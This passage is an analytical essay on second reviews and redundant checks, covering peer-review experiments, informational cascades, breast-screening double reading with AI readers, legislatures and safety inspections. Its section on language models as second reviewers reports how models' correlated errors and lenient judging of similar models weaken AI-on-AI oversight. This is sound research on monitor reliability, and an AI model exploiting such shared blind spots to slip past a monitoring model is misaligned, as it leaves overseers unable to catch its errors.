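Experiments show the same pattern of early gains. Duke Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes an experiment in which the right answer was $69 and a single person's average error was $45. Averaging two people's answers cut the error to $35, and adding a third person's cut it to $30. Averaging helps when one person guesses too high and another too low, because their errors partly cancel. If everyone guesses too high, it removes much less of the error.

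In Yaniv and Milyavsky's *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, students estimated the dates of historical events, saw other students' estimates, and could then revise their own. Their average error fell by 27 per cent with two outside opinions, 28 per cent with four and 33 per cent with eight. They would have done better to take the median of all the estimates, but they gave little weight to opinions far from their own and kept their original answer in nearly 40 per cent of cases. A decision maker who treats an advisory second opinion this way will give it the least weight when it differs most from their own view.

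All of this concerns averages, and majority votes can behave differently. Kaniovski (2008) proved that positive correlation between votes makes a jury of equally able members less likely to be right, and that adding members to such a jury can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size.

### Two committees and the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice sent a random tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The reviewers in the second experiment did not know that anyone else was judging the same paper.

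| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 figures may overstate how often the committees agreed, because they include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6 per cent.

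If every paper had a right answer, at least one committee was wrong each time the two disagreed, so their average error rate in 2021 was at least 11.5 per cent. The experiment sets no upper limit on that rate, because both committees may have been wrong about papers on which they agreed. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, which would make the committees' decisions consistent but not correct.

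The counts imply a correlation between the two committees' decisions of about 0.33 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. Neither figure measures *r*, because *r* describes cases of one kind and these figures mix good papers with bad ones. Committees can agree because both recognise quality. If half of all proposals were safe, the decisions of the two independent bodies in the example would have a correlation of about 0.5 across all proposals, even though *r* is 0 among safe proposals and among unsafe ones.

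Cortes and Lawrence used the citations each 2014 paper had received about seven years later as an outside measure of quality. They found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among accepted papers, and a weak one (0.22) among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that the reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. This is not strong evidence that the reviewers were bad judges, because citations are a rough guide to quality and a comparison within the accepted papers leaves out most of the variation in scores.

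Most of the senior reviewers who answered a survey about the 2021 disagreements called the paper borderline or stood by their own committee's decision. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Both kinds of case count equally towards the disagreement rate, although a second body is much more useful when the first has missed a flaw. The organisers distinguished between them by accepting a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers on that ground.

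The ethics results are closer to a safety review. One committee flagged 23 papers for possible ethical problems and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. So a second set of reviewers raised many concerns that the first had not. We can't tell from the experiment how many of those concerns were justified.

### Language models as second reviewers

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can review a document in minutes, and developers already use such models to grade other models' work. Adding a second model is cheap, so its value depends mainly on whether it makes different mistakes from the first.

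A second reviewer that shares the first one's blind spots often adds no information. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

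Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right at least 91 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, average accuracy was only 71 per cent and the correlation was 0.60. If a correlation of 0.56 applied to the unsafe proposals in the example, the second body would stop 7 of them instead of 16.

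Shared blind spots may not explain all of this correlation. Strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions that are hard for every model. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for weaker models, and the correlation among strong models barely changed on the first data set. But this adjustment would miss questions that are hard only for strong models. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because several models that gave the right answer would all be marked wrong.

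Researchers often convert the average correlation between reviewers' errors, *r*, into an effective number of independent reviewers, which for *n* reviewers is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). This number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many reviewers there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

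Choosing a second reviewer model from a different supplier helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the error correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from other research and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

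Models also tend to mark similar models leniently. Goel and colleagues report that one of Alibaba's Qwen models, acting as a judge, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Across nine judges, marks were higher for models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Shared mistakes would produce this result without favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as right.

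Ladha's advice to look for reviewers who make different errors has some support. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of strong models and those of weaker, openly available models. Adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of reviewers, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 per cent by themselves. On the safety data, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0 for those three.

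*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment closer to an actual second review. It used 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from its being different. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one. The experiment was small, and the records of the same-model reviews are incomplete.

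Agreement between models can still be good evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that picking the answer on which several separately trained models agree can work better than using a model trained to grade each reasoning step, and that the decisive condition is uncorrelated errors. The method suits mathematics, where independent mistakes usually lead to different wrong answers. But a decision to approve or refuse has only one wrong answer, so two models that both err will always agree.

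A veto also lets a single dissenter block a decision that a majority would pass. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of them, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. On many questions, then, the majority outvoted a model that was right. Requiring unanimity would have blocked those wrong answers, but it would also have held up many correct ones because one model disagreed.

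Anyone planning to use a model as a second reviewer can estimate *r* beforehand by giving both reviewers cases with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend this, and their methods needed about 100 such cases. They also show that an average can mislead. When they altered the data so that one group of models failed together, the measured correlation between the models' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority's decisions became less reliable. Testers can also include only the flaws they already know about. If both reviewers would miss a danger that nobody has yet recognised, they will pass the test and then approve the same unsafe proposal.

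## What changes when the second reviewer sees the first decision

Reviewers with different training and different tests can still make the same mistake if one sees what the other decided and follows it. The one who follows need not be lazy or deferring to rank, because even a careful reviewer who wants only the right outcome can have good reason to set her own evidence aside. Two 1992 articles explained why, one by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who called the effect an informational cascade. Both concern people who decide in turn and can see what earlier people did, but not what they knew.

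### How a reasonable reviewer comes to copy

In the running example of 1,000 proposals, the first body approves 810 safe and 20 unsafe ones. The second body knows that the first approved them, but not why. Its own evidence counts against 97 of them, 81 safe and 16 unsafe.

Suppose both bodies think a wrongful approval is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the second body refuses the 97 proposals it doubts, it prevents 16 wrongful approvals, which are as bad as 64 wrongful refusals, but causes 81 wrongful refusals. It therefore does better to approve all 97. After the first approval, each proposal is so likely to be safe that one unfavourable examination isn't enough to justify refusing it. The second body therefore approves everything it receives, whatever it finds, and its approval carries no information.

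A third body that understands this learns nothing from the second approval. It faces the same odds as the second body did, so it approves everything too, and so would a tenth. The 20 unsafe proposals would then have ten approvals each, all based on one examination. If three bodies instead examined all 1,000 proposals without seeing each other's verdicts, and a proposal went ahead when at least two favoured it, more safe proposals would pass (about 875) and fewer unsafe ones (about 10).

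Copying starts later when wrongful approvals are more harmful. If they are ten times as bad as wrongful refusals, the second body should act on its doubts. A third body that sees two informative approvals should then approve despite its own doubts. Bikhchandani and his co-authors stressed that cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. In the four-to-one case, two reviewers who published their doubts would provide enough evidence to overturn ten approvals.

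A second body that copies the first is acting reasonably. In the four-to-one case, it would do more harm than good by following its own evidence, so giving it a veto was the mistake. But copying misleads outsiders if they count ten approvals as ten pieces of evidence. It also does harm when the second body overrates the first and drops doubts that should have stopped a proposal.

### Hiding the verdict or sharing the evidence

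Blinded review prevents copying, but it is hard to combine with a rule that both bodies must approve. If the second body receives only the proposals that the first approved, it already knows the first verdict. To hide the verdict, the organisers must also send it the refused proposals, so it examines 1,000 proposals instead of 830. Even then, a reviewer can reason, as the strategic jurors did, that her verdict matters only if the first body approved, and she may relax her standard as a result. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking her for a score or a list of faults and using a fixed rule to make the decision.

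Blinding the second reviewer to the first reviewer's findings withholds useful clues. An engineer who does not know that a colleague found a hairline crack near one weld may spend the afternoon inspecting the others.

The alternative is to give the second body all the evidence behind the first verdict to weigh with its own. In the earlier example with safety scores, pooling the evidence did better than two separate vetoes. But the files take time to read, and examiners cannot always write down what they noticed. The first body also chooses what goes into the file, and a reviewer who starts from its analysis may focus on the same issues and miss the same problems.

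As a compromise, both reviewers can record their findings blind and then exchange evidence before anyone decides. This requires two full examinations and a discussion. People who have already committed to an answer may also be slow to change it. Students in Yaniv and Milyavsky's experiment, for example, often kept their original estimates.

### Two readers and an arbitrator

Breast screening offers unusually good evidence on this because many programmes have two people read every scan. Each reader either clears a woman or recalls her for further tests, and those tests show which recalls were right.

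*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The first reader alone recalled 4.76 per cent of the women and found cancer in 0.80 per cent. With two readers, the programme recalled fewer women (4.08 per cent) and found more cancers (in 0.88 per cent).

Clearing a woman corresponds to approving a proposal, so a joint approval rule would have cleared only the women whom both readers cleared. If the readers had kept the same standards, the programme would have recalled the other 6.19 per cent, or 49,857 women. The English centres instead sent disagreements to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group decided, and the programme recalled 32,863. The second reader flagged additional women, and the arbitrators cleared many of those who had been flagged wrongly.

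*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch screens in which neither reader saw the other's decision and an alarm from the second reader alone led to a recall. The second reader recalled 612 women whom the first had cleared, and 82 of them had cancer. Detection rose from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens, but recalls also rose, from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent. There were about six and a half extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. A joint approval rule normally involves this trade-off between detection and false alarms.

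The English comparison probably slightly overstates the benefit of double reading. No centre used a single reader, so the researchers estimated the results of single reading from the first reader's decisions. If the first reader wanted to recall a woman but the arbitrators decided against it, she had no further tests, and any cancer she had was not counted as one the first reader would have found.

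Among the 627 cancers that only the second reader found, the invasive ones were smaller on average than other invasive cancers (14.2 millimetres, compared with 16.7) and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. A larger share of the 627 were ductal carcinoma in situ, a growth that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Finding these cancers early could save lives, but could also lead to treatment some women never needed.

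### What readers do when they can see

English breast screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used this variation in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* to study 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres between 2012 and 2014. When a reader switched on blinding, the software replaced the first opinion with the word "Entered". Blinding was on for 34.2 per cent of the women, but it was not randomly assigned. It was standard at 14 centres, absent at 23 and mixed at six.

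Second readers seemed to copy decisions to recall a woman, but not decisions to clear her. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her in an estimated 74.7 per cent of cases if they could see that decision, and 69.8 per cent if they could not. When the first reader had cleared her, the second reader recalled her in about 2.3 per cent of cases either way. Copied recalls matter because, at most centres, a case skipped arbitration when both readers recalled the woman.

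After arbitration, centres and sessions with blinded second readers recalled 3.96 per cent of women, compared with 4.16 per cent where the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Among the women recalled, 22.1 per cent had cancer in the blinded group and 20.6 per cent in the unblinded group. The cancer detection rates were 0.88 per cent with blinding and 0.86 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

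Copying cannot explain all of the difference in recalls. First readers have no earlier decision to copy, yet their recall rate was also lower where the second reader was blinded, by 0.26 percentage points compared with 0.45 for second readers. Blinded centres may have had more experienced staff or different patients, or first readers may have behaved differently because they knew a colleague would see their decision. Differences between centres are a less likely explanation because the result was similar at the six centres that used both methods, but readers there still chose when to use blinding. The evidence for copying is stronger than the evidence that blinding improved the programme's results.

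Under a joint approval rule, copying is dangerous when the second reviewer follows an approval. The English study found no sign of this, but an earlier Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, suggests it can happen. In the Dutch programme, a recall by either reader was enough to send a woman for tests, so the second reader could not overrule the first reader's recall.

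| | England, first decision hidden | England, first decision visible | Netherlands, first decision hidden | Netherlands, first decision visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who settled disagreements | Arbitrators | Arbitrators | Nobody: one alarm was enough | Nobody: one alarm was enough |
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| False alarms, as a share of all women | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
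| Share of cancers that screening caught | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 75.5% |

In the Dutch study, seeing the first decision could change the outcome only if second readers cleared women they would otherwise have recalled. Screening caught a smaller share of cancers when second readers could see the first decision, which fits that explanation, but the first readers may also have differed between the two groups.

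Arbitration might explain why English readers did not copy clearances. In England, a reader who doubts a colleague's all-clear can flag the case and let arbitrators decide, whereas in the Dutch programme that doubt alone would send the woman for tests. Neither study tested this explanation. But the Dutch programme is closer to a joint approval rule, and blinding there increased detection substantially and false alarms modestly.

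### Replacing one reader with AI

Software can read a scan without knowing what a radiologist decided, so when AI replaces one of two readers, at least the AI's reading isn't copied from the radiologist's. In a Swedish study of 2021–22 by Dembrower and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists could not see the AI's results when they read the scans. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) covered 13 studies and 1.03 million screens, and found that programmes using AI in various ways had about the same detection and recall rates as ordinary double reading.

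*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of directly replacing the second reader with AI that includes real arbitrators. It used past scans of 45,602 women from two London centres and substituted a Google system's decision for the second reader's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. Because the scans were old, the researchers could also check which women had developed cancer in the following 39 months.

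A human reader plus AI did about as well as two humans. The pairing caught 49.2 per cent of the cancers that appeared by the end of the follow-up, compared with 48.0 per cent for two humans, and correctly cleared 96.8 per cent of healthy women, compared with 96.5 per cent. Human readings fell by 46 per cent, after the researchers allowed for scans that the AI could not process, but arbitrations rose by 53 per cent. Even if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by about 40 per cent.

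The AI had flagged many more cancers than these totals show. The programme cleared some women who then developed symptoms of cancer before their next screening. Before arbitration, at least one of the first reader and the AI had flagged 32.4 per cent of these cancers, compared with 15.4 per cent for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8 and 5.9 per cent. A second reviewer is valuable when its errors differ from the first reviewer's, as the AI's did, but the arbitrators' decisions removed most of that benefit.

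The arbitrators had some excuse for overruling 93 of the AI's correct recalls, since they also overruled it in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it recalled a healthy woman. Experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 24 it had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still overruled it. They could see which opinion came from the AI, so the study cannot separate distrust of the AI from disagreement about the image. More than half of the readers said afterwards that they found the AI unreliable on calcium deposits or on cases with earlier scans, which the AI did not use.

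Simulations can miss this loss. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same system, replacing the second reader in simulation raised detection by 17.7 per cent. Warren and colleagues used live arbitrators and found no significant increase. The GEMINI study in Scotland reported 10.4 per cent more cancers, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026). The study covered 10,889 women, and The ASCO Post's *AI integration in breast cancer screening increases detection rate* describes it as a mixture of live use and simulation.

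The best evidence from a randomised trial concerns a different arrangement, in which radiologists read scans with help from an AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and it marked suspicious areas for them. The radiologists were therefore not working independently of the AI.

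Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the group with ordinary double reading, and both groups had the same rate of correct clearances. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that reading work was 44 per cent lower with AI. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This difference could be chance, though the trial ruled out a large increase. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. The rest of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that later screenings would have found, or ones that would never have caused trouble.

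MASAI shows that a programme can reserve the second reading for the scans most likely to need it, but not what happens if AI replaces the second reader. EDITH, a British trial, should help to answer that. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, describes a plan to compare two readers, AI as the second reader, and AI triage among 660,000 women. Recruitment has started at the first of 30 sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

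### Two chambers with the same aims

Screening readers all want to find cancer without alarming healthy women. Bentham thought a second legislative chamber with the same aims as the first was useless, while Wilson thought it gave a second source of information. *An Informational Rationale for Congruent Bicameralism* (Rogers, 2001) supports Wilson with a mathematical model in which a second chamber can improve laws even with preferences identical to the first's. The two chambers are "acoustically separated", so members of one do not take part in the other's debate.

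Separating the chambers resembles Sieyès's plan for sections to debate in different rooms. Like blinding, it helps prevent one chamber from copying another's decision. Chambers with shared aims can exchange evidence honestly more easily, but they are also more tempted to copy each other because they have good reason to trust each other's votes.

Rogers's result shows that similar chambers can add information, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. They may not gather separate evidence because of the reliance effect, and one may copy the other's decision and ignore its own evidence.

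### The size of the majority as evidence

A second body that ignores its own evidence can still change the outcome if it sees how strongly the first body favoured a proposal. *Voting in the Bicameral Congress* (Iaryczower, Katz and Saiegh, 2012) argues that the US Senate treats bills from the House of Representatives this way. The study covers bills that the House decided by recorded vote between 1991 and 2006.

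In one model, a bill is either good or poor, and each legislator has some private information about which. Some House members vote according to this information, while others always vote yes or always vote no. Senators see the count, ignore their own information, and pass the bill only if enough of the House members who used their information voted yes.

The estimates imply that a bill needed the support of about four fifths of the House to pass the Senate, but many of those votes carried no information because they came from members who always vote yes. With figures close to the averages in the study, a House of 435 has about 213 members who always vote yes, 13 who always vote no and 209 who vote based on what they know. A bill must win about 144 of the 209, or a little over two thirds. Adding the 213 automatic supporters gives 357 votes, or 82 per cent of the House. The threshold varied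 from 62 per cent for foreign relations to 89 per cent for spending bills.

This Senate adds no evidence about the bill, so it is more like the stricter single body described earlier than an independent second reviewer. But in the model, its higher bar makes House votes more informative. Suppose a House member wants strong evidence before she supports a bill. Under a bare majority rule, her vote matters only when her colleagues are almost evenly split, which is weak evidence for the bill, so she would vote no whatever she knew. If the Senate requires a larger House majority, her vote matters only when the evidence is already fairly strong, and she can vote on her own information.

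The strictness also blocks some good bills. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that a good bill was on average about twice as likely to fail as a poor bill was to pass. Among bills handled by the Judiciary Committee, good bills failed almost 60 per cent of the time, while poor ones passed less than 1 per cent of the time. Spending bills were the exception to the pattern.

Bills that passed the House with larger majorities did better in the Senate. The Senate rejected bills mostly by never taking them up. The article gives two counts of how often this happened, 37 per cent and 45 per cent of the bills that reached the Senate. House bills that came to a Senate vote without amendments almost always passed.

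The four-fifths threshold and the error rates depend on the model. Nobody checked later whether the bills were good, so the researchers inferred each bill's quality from the pattern of House votes, assuming that quality was what the informed members disagreed about. They also chose the version of the model in which senators ignore their own information, because the Senate rarely votes a House bill down. But a Senate that examined bills carefully in committee and never brought the bad ones to a vote could leave a similar record.

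Bills with large majorities might also do better simply because senators and House members like the same things. Iaryczower and colleagues tested a standard model in which everyone votes for the policy closest to their own views. It predicted that 95 per cent of the bills would pass the Senate under simple majority rule, or 78 per cent if they needed three fifths. In fact 20 per cent passed without amendment, much closer to the 28 per cent that their own model predicted. But the standard model predicted individual House votes slightly better, with 81 per cent correct against 78. It also leaves out crowded timetables and leaders who keep bills off the floor, either of which could stop a bill that most senators would have supported.

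## How a second check changes the effort of both reviewers

A second body can change a decision before it examines anything, because reviewers who expect a check may work differently. They may take more care (the deterrent effect) or less (the reliance effect). They may also refuse sound proposals to avoid the embarrassment of being overruled.

A joint approval rule encourages the first body to be too cautious, because the second body sees only what the first approved and so can expose its wrongful approvals but not its wrongful refusals. In the running example, another day of testing might cut a lone body's wrongful approvals from 20 to 10 without reducing the 810 safe proposals it approves. The body could also get down to 10 by raising its bar on the safety scores from 0.84 to 1.28, but it would then approve only about 720 safe proposals. Someone who looks only at the approved proposals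 could easily mistake the higher bar for better work.

### How much care two reviewers can lose

If the second body stays careful and independent, the first can stop reviewing altogether without letting through more unsafe proposals than one careful body did. The first body then approves all 1,000 proposals, the second passes 810 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones, and requiring a second approval adds only delay.

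The first body can approve far fewer unsafe proposals if the second is also lax. The share of unsafe proposals that gets past both is the product of their approval rates, and it has to stay below the first body's original 20 per cent. If the second body approves half of the unsafe proposals it sees, the first has to approve less than 40 per cent of those submitted. If the second approves 80 per cent, the limit for the first falls to 25 per cent, only slightly above its original rate.

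If both bodies become equally less careful and their decisions are independent, each can approve up to about 45 per cent of unsafe proposals before more than 20 per cent pass both, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the limit for each body falls to about 31 per cent.

Slack reviewers often approve proposals unread. If each body did this with a random 31 per cent of proposals and examined the rest properly, the pair would approve about 20 unsafe proposals, as one careful body would. But the pair would do worse overall, because it would approve only about 780 safe proposals, fewer than one careful body would. If both bodies approved the same proposals unread, perhaps those from a supplier they both trust, they would reach 20 unsafe approvals with only one proposal in six unread.

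### Surgeons who expected a second opinion

In the 1970s, some American insurers began to require a second opinion before elective surgery. Massachusetts adopted the rule for Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, in 1976. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, the research firm Abt Associates found that the programme reduced the volume of surgery by 20 per cent and saved about $1 million a year. The Inspector General credits the sentinel effect, in which surgeons recommend fewer operations because they know another doctor will review their advice. Voluntary programmes did not have this effect, because most patients never asked for a second opinion.

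Part of the 20 per cent fall in surgery may come from patients who gave up an operation after an unfavourable second opinion. In an early New York programme, 18.7 per cent of second opinions did not support surgery, and in Michigan half of the patients who got an unfavourable opinion had the operation anyway. If Massachusetts had resembled both, patients' decisions would have cut surgery by about 9 per cent, and the rest of the fall would mean that surgeons proposed about 12 per cent fewer operations. This is a rough guess, because the programmes differed.

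Later results were weaker. Michigan ended its programme in 1990. Wisconsin's programme still reduced surgery, but its savings exceeded its costs for only one of the two procedures researchers examined. Private insurers reported that the early savings had disappeared because second doctors usually confirmed the first recommendation. This could have happened either because surgeons had stopped proposing doubtful operations or because second doctors had become deferential. Michigan officials believed that surgeons had grown used to review and changed their habits, which would mean that the programme had become less useful because it had worked.

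Evidence on a related practice, insurers' advance review of hospital treatment, also suggests that doctors make a one-time adjustment. The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) describes an analysis that linked such review to 13 per cent fewer admissions and 6 per cent lower spending, but to little change in how fast either grew afterwards. The committee found the evidence on second-opinion programmes weaker still. Another review, *Cost and value of second surgical opinion programs*, found that every study had a serious flaw, such as a poor control group or too short a duration.

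Surgeons and hospitals might also have become too cautious and withheld care that patients needed. Two studies of Medicare patients found no sign that advance review caused appreciable harm. In an American Medical Association survey, almost a third of doctors said that delayed or refused authorisation had made patients worse. But only 30 per cent of the doctors contacted replied, and annoyed doctors were probably the most likely to reply.

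### Auditors who expected a re-check

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives much better evidence of deterrence, from a randomised experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors reported to a state regulator that could strike off anyone who filed false reports. The regulator was therefore meant to be a second check on every audit, with a serious penalty available, but it thought the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Plants typically paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors had presumably taken none. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 29 per cent of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

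The researchers put half of the plants under a new system. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the plants, which could no longer count on a favourable report, cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

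The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it cannot isolate the effect of the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues think re-checks alone would have been a weak incentive, because plants would still have preferred auditors with a reputation for leniency.

The accuracy bonus does not seem to explain the result on its own either. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. Doing the work properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, so on these averages an honest auditor kept 26,500 rupees, less than the 35,000 kept by one who invented the numbers. Auditors probably also feared losing their licence or future assignments.

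### Nurses who check each other's work

Reliance is harder to measure, because nobody records the effort they saved. Children's hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The nurses nearly always did the required double-check, but rarely independently. Usually the check was "primed", meaning the second nurse already had the first nurse's answer. Errors were no less frequent or severe with primed checks than with a single nurse's check. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

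Westbrook and colleagues also found that errors were rarer and less serious when nurses chose to do a double-check that the rules did not require. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have asked for, but those who ask for one may be more careful anyway. The study was observational and cannot separate reduced effort from copying.

Sometimes the second nurse looks at a mistake and still misses it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses had discussed the faulty step without seeing that it was wrong. More effort would probably have helped, but not every nurse can give more. The main reasons nurses skip these checks include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary,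 according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research.

### More guards and more missed checks

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why nuclear sites might become less secure when guards are added. The first is social shirking, his term for the reliance effect. The second is common-mode error, a fault that defeats several safeguards at once, as when one of the new guards helps the thieves. This is less of a worry under a joint approval rule, because a corrupt second reviewer cannot approve anything alone. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take bigger risks. In the running example, an independent second body cuts unsafe approvals from 20 to 4 per hundred, so proposers would have to submit five times as many unsafe proposals to cancel the benefit.

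Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates at real sites. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only that managers should think carefully about the number of guards, not that more guards would fail to improve security.

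Several checks failed together at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in August 2007. Crews loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads, and the bomber flew them to Louisiana. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four groups should have checked the missiles first. DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* reports that the crew hauling the missiles did not inspect them and the control centre did not look up their status. The navigator checked the right wing, where the missiles were correctly disarmed, but not the left. Handlers in Louisiana then followed the procedure and found the warheads.

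If each of four groups independently skipped its check one time in ten, all four would fail together once in 10,000 transfers. A common cause could make that far more likely, and the US Air Force investigation suggests there was one. It blamed a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership. The base had once marked nuclear missiles with orange cones and several placards, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. Some crews may have skipped a check because they trusted the others to do theirs, but slack discipline across the base could have produced the same result.

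Outside inspectors should have noticed the decline. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that Larry Welch, the retired general who led a review for the Defense Department, told the Senate that the scope of inspections had become "too thin". Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that about three years later the same advisory board recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units. The two findings are compatible, since one thorough inspection may reveal more than several shallow ones.

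### Legislators without enough time

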